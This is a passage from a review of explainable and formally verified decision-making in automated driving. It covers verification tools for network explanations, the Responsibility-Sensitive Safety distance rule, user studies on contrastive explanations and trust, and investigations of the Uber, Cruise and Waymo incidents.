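Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that gives no formal guarantee. They placed the parts of the image that Anchors had selected over 1,000 other images, and the output stayed the same every time for only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. They report 100% for VeriX, but the comparison favors VeriX because its guarantee covers changes of 0.5% to the pixels outside the explanation, not a completely new background.

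The early method was slow, averaging 14 minutes for a traffic sign, and later work has mostly tried to speed it up:

- VeriX+, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe, tests pixels in groups and splits a group only if the test fails.
- Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, replace the network with a much smaller one, constructed so that any explanation proved for the small network also holds for the original.
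- Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, a collaboration that includes Airbus, calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of many pixels and free them all at once if even that limit could not change the output. They need the combined limit because two pixels can be harmless separately and still change the output together.
- FaVeX, by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuses work from one test in the next.

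| Program | Images | ε | Average pixels in explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 | 14 minutes |
| VeriX+ | traffic signs | 1% | 356 | 4 minutes |
| FAME | traffic signs | 1% | 322 | 7 seconds |
| FaVeX, largest network | small colour photographs | 6% | 733 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

*The networks and computers differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.*

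Boumazouza and colleagues also ran VeriX+ on their own computer, where it took 185 seconds for the traffic signs. FAME is much faster partly because its limits are deliberately conservative. They may fail to show that an irrelevant pixel is irrelevant, so the explanation is sound but minimal only relative to that verifier.

De Palma and colleagues give the best idea of how far these guarantees scale. They tested networks with 20 to 230,000 activations, the units whose on-or-off behaviour makes verification hard. For the largest network, which had 17.2 million parameters, the standard kind of explanation took about seven hours per small colour photograph. The verifier repeatedly timed out, and the search found no altered image showing that any of the selected pixels was needed.

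They therefore put pixels on which the verifier timed out into a separate category, "unknown", and let them vary in later tests. This cut the time to under two hours. Of the 733 pixels in the average explanation, 467 came with an altered image that changed the output and 266 remained unknown. Separating the two groups is more accurate than reporting them as one set, though the averages come from only three images. The network had also been specially trained to be easier to verify.

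Driving models are much larger. Alpamayo 2 Edge, the small version intended for cars, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest network De Palma and colleagues tested, and it outputs a trajectory instead of one of ten labels. It will therefore probably be some time before a proof of this kind is feasible for a whole driving model, although one is already feasible for a small component such as a sign classifier.

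For such a component, an investigator could treat an unusually large explanation as a sign that the network had probably made a mistake. In one test of VeriX+, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to get a proof despite the size of driving networks is to prove something about the rules a car must obey, however it chooses its actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It aims to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, so that a theorem rules out collisions if cars comply with them (Hasuo, 2022, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*).

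One rule sets the minimum distance, d, between a car and the car ahead:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately.

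Suppose the car that hit the braking car from behind was automated too. Both were travelling at 10 metres per second, about 22 mph. Let ρ be 1 second, a 2 m/s², b 4 m/s² and B 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 1 = 11 metres before it starts to brake and 12² / 8 = 18 metres while braking. The front car stops in 10² / 16 = 6.25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 11 + 18 − 6.25 = 22.75 metres.

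If the log records the rear car 15 metres behind, the car had breached the rule, and an investigator can ask why the gap was 15 metres rather than at least 22.75. The question states its foil explicitly, and the foil is something the car should have done. The answer might be that the car misjudged the distance, or that another vehicle had just pulled out from between them.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, in which cars must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. Only an obligation supplies a foil in this way. If the gap had been 25 metres, someone could still ask why it was not 40, but the rule would give no reason to expect 40.

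A published rule also makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient foil after a crash. Some choice remains, because someone has to set the values in the formula. With a response time of half a second instead of one, the minimum distance falls to 14.1 metres, so the same car at 15 metres has obeyed the rule. An investigator would want to know who chose the response time and whether the car could meet it.

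### Where the guarantees stop

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents longitudinal collisions, those between a car and the one ahead of it. The proof covers a model of moving cars, and a real car can depart from that model. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the theorem remains true, but one of its assumptions no longer holds. The minimum distance in the example rises to 28.75 metres, so a car that keeps the 23 metres that the original calculation allows could still crash.

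*Slow Down, Move Over* addresses part of this problem by deriving monitors from the proved model. These programs check whether the cars in a simulation behave as the model assumes, and testers can take any counterexamples back to the model. In a real car, such monitors could check only what the sensors detect.

A proof also covers only the property someone specified. The following-distance rule applies to the car behind, so a car in front that brakes for no good reason does not breach it. NHTSA investigated Zoox for this kind of needless braking. A company could prove that its cars always obey the distance rule even if they brake needlessly.

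Explanations of single actions cover far fewer situations. The abductive set {obstacle, close} guarantees that the rule will make the car brake whenever both inputs are true. It doesn't cover what the car does about a distant obstacle when travelling fast. For a neural network, the guarantee is narrower still. An explanation of why the network recognised one stop sign, with ε at 1%, covers only images that match the original exactly at the fixed pixels and stay within 1% of it everywhere else. A second later, the car has moved and nearly every pixel has changed, so the proof no longer applies.

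## Experiments and surveys with people

Researchers show explanations to people and measure their responses because a proof can establish that an explanation is correct but not that anyone will find it useful. Some measure whether people like the explanation, others whether they trust the system more afterwards, and a few whether they understand what the system did or can predict what it will do next.

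These outcomes are easy to confuse. A passenger in the braking car might like the explanation "I braked to keep you safe" and trust the car more, but be no better at predicting whether it will brake beside the next parked van. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), an early study of partly automated driving, Koo and colleagues aimed to improve drivers' understanding, trust and performance together. Later experiments suggest that an explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

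### Which explanations people like

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 ordinary people to explain how cars behaved in short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person watched seven of 14 animations and explained one car's behaviour in each, in several ways. In one animation, a car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and the car brakes sharply as a child appears. Another 382 people then each rated 13 explanations of a single scene, using five-point scales for how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score.

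Explanations of the car's purpose and explanations of what had influenced it both scored higher than counterfactual ones. The effects were small, at 0.09 and 0.10, where zero would mean no difference. The best predictor of quality was whether an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, whatever type of explanation the writer had intended. Half the writers believed a person was driving the car and half believed it drove itself, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings.

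The result suggests that people would rather hear what an action was for than what would have prevented it. It doesn't count against naming a foil, because the explanations of purpose answered a contrastive question, although one with a vague foil. The researchers had asked the writers why the car took its actions "over different actions to reach its goal". For the counterfactual explanations, they had asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. They used the word "contrastive" for the counterfactual explanations when they instructed the judges, which could make the result look like a dislike of contrastive explanations in general.

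The quality of the writing seems to have mattered more than the type of explanation. For a scene in which a car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians, the published examples of purpose explanations scored between 2.06 ("It just followed the directions") and 4.8, and the counterfactual examples between 2.13 and 4.33. Most explanations (73%) contained at least two types. Longer explanations generally scored higher, so brevity may be a poor reason to recommend contrastive explanations.

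No planner produced the animations, so there was no decision for an explanation to be faithful to. The judges rated only how well each explanation fit the video.

CEMA explains the actions a car's planner chooses by simulating other ways the traffic could have moved. For the user study in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, 54 people wrote explanations for the four scenes on which the researchers had tested CEMA. For each scene, the researchers mixed the 25 best-rated human explanations with five of CEMA's, and 200 new participants rated random selections of ten.

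The human explanations scored on average 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a gap that could be due to chance. When the researchers did not put CEMA's explanations in bold, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. So people liked CEMA's explanations at least as much as the best ones by non-experts. The study did not compare CEMA's contrastive answers with its other answers.

Winikoff made that kind of comparison in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. He recruited 161 people online and analysed the responses of 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently about trust. Participants read about three situations for each machine. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. At the end, everyone said whether they preferred the full or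 the contrastive explanation for each situation.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the pancake situations. They preferred the full explanation in the third pancake situation and the first drone situation, and had no significant preference in the other two. Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full explanation in the third pancake situation because of the foil used in the contrastive one. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by throwing. The contrastive explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone would want to know if they were wondering why the robot flipped it at all.

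Before participants saw the two versions together, they had also rated the quality of the explanations they received. Those ratings did not differ significantly between contrastive and full explanations in any of the six situations. People may notice what a contrastive explanation omits, or how much shorter it is, only when they can compare it with the full version.

### Whether explanations increase trust

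In Winikoff's experiment, people who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than did people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones.

The group that received no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. It is therefore hard to argue that the contrastive explanations built trust. They may only have reduced it less than the full explanations did. In two situations, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff guesses that an explanation can be too long or complex. A full explanation also gives people more conditions and preferences to disagree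 with.

In the CEMA study, half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in automated vehicles before reading the explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was slightly higher, by 0.11 points, in the group that answered afterwards. But everyone read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the design cannot show which of them caused the increase. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, but they may already have viewed automated cars favourably. In Winikoff's experiment, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38).

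*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reviews two earlier simulation studies whose results are just as mixed. Ha and colleagues found that when people perceived a high risk, they trusted the car most if its explanations attributed its actions to causes. Schneider and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on people's experience during or after a simulated ride.

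More trust is not always better. Suppose a car performs eight safe manoeuvres and two dangerous ones, and passengers approve of half of each. If an explanation persuades them to approve of all ten, their trust has doubled, but they now accept two dangerous manoeuvres instead of one. A useful explanation would increase approval of the safe manoeuvres and reduce approval of the dangerous ones. To test whether an explanation does this, researchers have to include a system that sometimes makes mistakes, but Winikoff describes the systems in his experiment as trustworthy.

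Gyevnar and colleagues came closer to the right question by asking judges whether an explanation helped them decide when to trust the car and when not to. The type of explanation made very little difference. Compared with counterfactual explanations, those citing purposes and those citing influences each had an effect of 0.04. These ratings measured the judges' opinion of their own judgement, because the study did not test whether they could tell a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

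People can trust a driving system too much before they receive any explanation. AI for Good's *Self-driving cars* describes an experiment by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, in which two groups learned about the same driver-assistance system. One group heard about the capabilities of "AutonoDrive" and the other about the limitations of "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe, wrongly, that the system could detect and respond to hazards. A company that explains only its car's successful manoeuvres could probably create a similar impression, even if every explanation were true.

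Faulty perception can also make explanations wrong. Omeiza put 39 people in an immersive driving simulator and varied how accurate the car's perception was and how specific its explanations were. A specific explanation can expose an error that a vague one conceals. A passenger who hears "stopping for a cyclist" and sees an empty lane knows that something is wrong, but might not notice the error after hearing "stopping for an obstacle". The specific explanation may well make the passenger more anxious, but a safety operator would need to hear it.

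### Whether people understand the system better

In the main experiment on understanding, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues (*Why Not Explain?*, 2021) showed 101 people image sequences of an automated car in ordinary driving, near misses, emergencies and collisions. Each participant received one type of explanation throughout: "what" (the action without its cause), "why", "why not" (contrastive) or "what if" (counterfactual).

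Participants then took a quiz that tested whether they understood the events and could say who was accountable. According to Omeiza and Kunze, the why-not group scored highest in every kind of event except near misses, and the type of explanation mattered most in collisions and emergencies. The why-not group was also the only one whose positive comments about trust became more frequent after the experience.

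This is the best evidence so far that contrastive explanations help people understand driving, but it is weaker than the ranking suggests. Winikoff notes that the why-not group's understanding was not significantly better than the why group's. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest difference. But the why-not group was significantly better at assigning accountability for an incident.

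The explanations also differed in content. In one near miss, another vehicle pulls out of a side road and the automated car stops. The "what" explanation was "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". The why-not explanation was that the car could not continue because a vehicle had unexpectedly moved into its path, and that vehicles on the side road must give way. Reading that rule would make it easier to decide who was at fault. The why-not group's advantage may therefore come partly from the rules in its explanations, and a "why" explanation that included the same rules might work as well.

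The "what" explanation in this example states a purpose, and the judges in the study by Gyevnar and colleagues tended to like explanations that do. But it leaves out who should have given way, so a reader could find it satisfying and still get the question about accountability wrong.

Winikoff asked people how well they felt they understood the machine. Contrastive explanations increased this feeling in one of the six situations (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because six separate tests would have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result even if the explanations made no difference.

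### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | People | Liking | Trust | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues | 101 | No clear comparison | Positive comments increased only in the why-not group | Why-not group scored highest except in near misses |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | 54 writers, 382 judges | Purposes and influences above counterfactuals | Almost no difference | Not tested |
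| CEMA | 54 writers, 200 judges | At least level with the best human explanations | Slightly higher after reading explanations | Not tested |
| Winikoff | 104 | Contrastive in two situations, full in two, neither in two | Contrastive above full; neither differed from no explanation | Self-rated only; higher in one situation of six |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023), in which an algorithm decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied with a counterfactual explanation than with a statement of what had caused the result. A counterfactual explanation might say that the person would have been below the limit after three units of alcohol. Such experiments have also found that counterfactual explanations help people predict an algorithm's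 decisions.

Counterfactual explanations suit an algorithm that applies a simple limit, because people can learn roughly where the limit is from one example. No single number determines whether a car brakes or changes lane on a busy road, so a passenger who hears "had there been no pedestrian, the car would have carried on" learns little about what it will do on the next street. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers a different setting, in which people work in teams with software agents. This large experiment found that counterfactual explanations helped and that confidence scores had shortcomings.

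The foil also differed between experiments, and the researchers nearly always chose it. When an automated car stops in the road, most people probably wonder why it did not carry on, and the near-miss example in *Why Not Explain?* used that comparison. Far fewer people would have expected the pancake robot to throw the pancake, so few would have asked the question that its explanation answered.

Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. One way to do this is to let people ask the car their own questions. In one experiment, people understood an automated car's decisions better when they received answers to typed questions than when they only watched it drive. The same researchers found that people ask questions that existing explanation methods do not readily answer.

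The timing of an explanation may matter too, although these experiments hardly tested it. In CEMA's sample conversations, one passenger sees a planned lane change on a display and asks about it beforehand, while another asks during the manoeuvre. The judges, however, read everything on a screen at their own pace. An explanation such as "it will decrease the time to the goal" could help a passenger decide whether to object to a manoeuvre before it starts, but would seem irrelevant after a collision.

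Different measures can produce different results for the same people. In four situations, Winikoff's participants had clear preferences when they compared explanations directly, but rated the explanations about equally when they saw only one version. Their preferences did not match their trust either. In the first drone situation, people preferred the full explanation, but the group that had received contrastive explanations trusted the drone more. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people's satisfaction with explanations may not match their ability to predict a system, and leave open whether explanations of purpose help with prediction.

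### The Molly Problem survey

The experiments gave people explanations and measured their reactions. The survey was about what people would want to know in the Molly Problem, the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) imaginary crash in which an empty car hits a girl and nobody sees it. The figures below come from symposium slides by Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU group behind the survey (Balcombe, 2022).

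| What the software should be able to recall | Respondents who expect it |
|---|---|
| Time and location of the collision | 99% |
| Speed at the point of collision | 98% |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
| Whether it detected Molly, and when | 96% |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| When it detected her as a human | 90% |
| What it did to reduce the danger | 96% |
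| Similar information about near misses | 88% |

Of the respondents, 73% expected software that could not recall such things to be banned from driving, 12% did not, and 15% were unsure.

These percentages do not represent the general public. The organisers circulated the survey before a panel discussion at the AI for Good summit in 2020 and had 300 responses by then, according to AI for Good. Anyone could take the survey through a link on ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, which describes the results as preliminary. People who follow a link from a UN technology agency are probably more interested in automated cars than most. The figures for near misses and for a ban were the same in 2020 as in Balcombe's slides two years later, so the published percentages may well come from those first 300 responses.

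Respondents also did not have to weigh recall against anything else, such as its price or the privacy of people whom the car's cameras record. In a related survey reported in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), people strongly preferred cars that would stop, call the police and record the scene after a crash, but they were willing to pay significantly less for this than their enthusiasm suggested. Most also believed that automated cars would do these things, apparently unaware that the cars could not fully do them and might not be required to.

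The percentages may be too high, but even accurate ones would show only a demand for records. Every item on the survey's list is a fact about what happened, when it happened or what the software detected, and none is a reason for choosing one action over another. The results are therefore not evidence that the public wants contrastive explanations.

The records would still make contrastive questions much easier to answer. Suppose they show that the car detected an object three seconds before the collision, identified it as a human one second before, and only then braked. An investigator asking why the car braked then rather than earlier would know to examine those two seconds. The cause might be slow recognition or a planner that does not brake for unidentified objects, and the times alone would not show which.

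### Safety operators and investigators

Most participants in these experiments were in the position of a passenger with plenty of time. A safety operator has to watch the road while listening, and may have only a second or two to take over. Having people read an explanation on a web page cannot show whether it would distract an operator at that moment.

Research on drivers who supervise automation is more relevant, though much of it does not involve explanations. Omeiza describes a study by Fu and colleagues (2020) of automatic emergency braking in cars that a driver must monitor. Higher levels of automation made drivers less vigilant and significantly worse at driving. Drivers reacted more when the system tended to under-report hazards, presumably because they could not rely on it. Reassuring explanations could also reduce vigilance, since an operator who hears a plausible reason for every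 manoeuvre may stop checking the system.

A simple display may serve an operator better than an explanation. In experiments by A. Kunze and colleagues (2019), which Omeiza also reviews, displaying the car's uncertainty at the edge of drivers' vision reduced their workload and improved their performance when they took over. A contrastive explanation of the same moment could perhaps be left until the car had stopped.

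Investigators have more time than the participants in the online experiments did, and unlike them, can check an explanation against logs or rerun the planner. Explanations that people like could be a problem in an investigation. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that describing a car as though it had intentions might draw attention away from the people who designed it. Their judges tended to rate statements like "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" highly, though this one omits who set the braking distance.

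A useful experiment for investigators would resemble the test of counterfactual driving images, in which people had to find a fault that researchers had built into a model. Researchers could give trained investigators the records of a simulated crash with a known cause, such as a planner with no rule about parked vans, and let half of them also ask contrastive questions. The researchers could then compare how many in each group found the cause, how long they took and how many confidently blamed the wrong component.

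## Crash investigations and audits

Crash investigators usually have to work out for themselves why a car behaved as it did, and their reports record which alternatives they compared that behaviour with. Three cases have enough published detail to follow these comparisons closely: a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona; a 2023 crash in San Francisco; and a series of incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

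Cases like these can show which questions matter after something goes wrong, but not how often an explanation would help, because agencies tend to investigate crashes that kill someone or reach the news. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, as in the braking-car example. That count doesn't show how many would have been easier to understand with a contrastive explanation.

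### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted by Uber with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at 39 mph with a safety operator at the wheel. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the obvious question was why the car kept going instead of braking.

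Uber gave the NTSB its recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings, and the investigators built a timeline from them.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Carried on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Carried on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Carried on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Carried on |
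| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | Carried on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Carried on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
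| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. It then predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, or that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way, which is why the car carried on for the first four seconds.

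The car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds has a different explanation. By then the car could not avoid her without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard it could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly it could apply the brakes (5 m/s³). Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

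The car slowed gently rather than braking hard because Uber had designed it to avoid braking needlessly, accepting the risk that it would brake too little and relying on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking what the remaining one was doing, problems that an engineer who asked only about the planner would have missed.

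### But-for tests and Why-Because Analysis

Courts and investigators often use the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Many things probably pass this test in the Tempe crash, including the discarded positions and the operator's inattention. The test doesn't rank them or identify which one somebody should have prevented.

Testing one design choice at a time can also miss causes that work together, because each choice can seem almost harmless alone. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and a second rule would have blocked hard braking. If Uber had removed only that second rule, the delay would have held back the brakes until 0.2 seconds before impact.

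The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what different changes would have achieved. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph.

| Change to the design | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Remove the one-second delay | Perhaps slightly below 39 mph, with an earlier alert |
| Allow hard braking to soften a crash | About 39 mph |
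| Make both changes | 30 to 35 mph |
| Make both changes and apply the brakes four times as quickly | 21 to 23 mph |

*The estimates assume that the brakes respond at once. The ranges depend on whether one includes the gentle slowing already under way for a planned turn.*

Uber later made all three changes, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes. The last row suggests that the limit on how quickly the car could apply its brakes mattered a good deal, although it is easier to overlook than the one-second delay.

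Why-Because Analysis is a more systematic way to do this kind of reasoning. Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed it for accident investigation, drawing on David Lewis's theory of causation. The analyst starts with the accident, writes down its immediate causes, then does the same for each of those causes. The result is a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, and the analyst checks it in two ways:

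- Each cause must pass a but-for test: without it, the effect would not have occurred.
- The causes of each event must be complete: if all of them occurred, the event would follow.

Part of a graph for the Tempe crash might look like this:

| Event | Immediate causes |
|---|---|
| The car did not brake hard | The software recognised the emergency late; its design then prevented hard braking; the operator did not brake; Volvo's own emergency braking was off |
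| The software recognised the emergency late | It predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's lane |
| It predicted the wrong path | Its classification kept changing; each change erased her earlier positions |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies; the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands |

The delay and the rule against softening a crash appear together as "its design then prevented hard braking" because neither passes the but-for test alone. For the wrong prediction, the completeness check shows that a graph listing only the changing classifications would be incomplete. Those changes would have done much less damage if the software had kept the woman's earlier positions.

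The analyst still has to choose where the graph starts. Starting from "the car did not brake hard" already includes a foil, braking hard, and starting from "the car entered the street at 45 mph" would lead to different causes.

### Replaying a crash with another driver or program

Investigators can use simulation to estimate what would have happened in the alternative case. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded if Uber's system had not switched it off. The simulations covered 20 variations of the woman's movements, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

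These results strongly favour Volvo's system, but Volvo produced them and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. An auditor should also ask why the simulated braking appears to exceed the system's stated limit. The NTSB states that the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. The car was travelling at just over 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so slowing to less than 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph.

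Uber and Volvo considered their two systems incompatible, so Uber could not simply have left Volvo's on. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority.

In a different replay, Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled the scene better, but it doesn't show which change was responsible, because the two versions differed in several ways.

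Once the new software brakes, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have detected, so the engineer has to simulate the rest of the scene.

Replacing the driver instead of the software raises the question of which driver to use. Waymo chose a fully attentive human after the Santa Monica crash. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose a reasonable automated vehicle instead, since such a vehicle may predict movements better than a person but be worse at interpreting a cyclist's attempt at eye contact. They would judge the real vehicle using a formula from negligence law, under which a risk is reasonably foreseeable if

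B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking precautions, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. In their example, a child follows a ball into a quiet street. The burden of stopping is 28,000 and the expected loss is 1,162,965, so the vehicle should have guarded against the risk. On a busy highway, stopping suddenly could cause another crash. The burden rises to 1,878,000 against an expected loss of 868,190, and the formula gives the opposite answer.

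The numbers are only illustrative, and the method needs experts to agree beforehand on how a reasonable vehicle drives. Kraus and colleagues also point out that contrastive and counterfactual explanations can identify causes, but people must still decide who is responsible.

### The Cruise car that moved off

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet.

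Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, after removing confidential material from Exponent's.

Exponent first considered why the car hit the pedestrian rather than stopping in time. It calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. A human driver would have needed at least 1.1 seconds to react, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

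The Cruise car looks less blameless when compared with one that anticipated the danger. The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent calculated that a car that started braking when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. Exponent did list the failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

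The more important question was why the car moved off rather than staying still. The software had misjudged the pedestrian's position and recorded a side impact, which made the car try to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the spot as a suitable place to stop.

Exponent also ruled out the plausible explanation that the car moved because its software did not know it had hit a person. The software had recognised the pedestrian only intermittently, but recognising her consistently would have made no difference, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian.

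The car made its final stop after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software was not tracking the pedestrian underneath. "It stopped to avoid hurting her further" would therefore be an unfaithful explanation, although stopping did have that effect.

Moving after a collision is sometimes acceptable. After the Waymo crash in Santa Monica, a remote employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA is examining both the car's approach to the school and Waymo's response after the impact. Investigators need to know whether the car, or the person directing it, had established that nobody was in danger before it moved.

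Cruise's managers and many of its staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the San Francisco crash. They met regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly in three meetings, and that Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise did not mention the dragging in its written reports to the agency until the third one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

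Quinn Emanuel described Cruise as preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed its car for the original collision, but did not find that the company had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. The video accurately showed why the Nissan's driver rather than Cruise was to blame for the first impact, but the regulators needed to know why the Cruise car had moved rather than stayed put. Better explanation software would not have helped the regulators unless someone had asked it that question.

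The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about those at General Motors.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation the agency opened after a media report. NHTSA wanted to know how Waymo had designed the software to follow school-bus laws and whether there had been similar incidents.

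Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as a contrast: cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does the same for another defect, in which a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. These descriptions give engineers the fact and the foil, but the engineers still have to find the cause.

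A remote employee's answer contributed to one later incident. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote employee to say whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The bus's external cameras were a possible source of evidence independent of Waymo.

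An explanation computed from the planner might be that the car drove on rather than waited because it took the signals to be inactive. This explanation could be faithful and still omit the employee who gave the wrong answer. Investigators also need to ask why the employee answered "No" rather than "Yes", and why the car relied on that answer while the stop arms were out.

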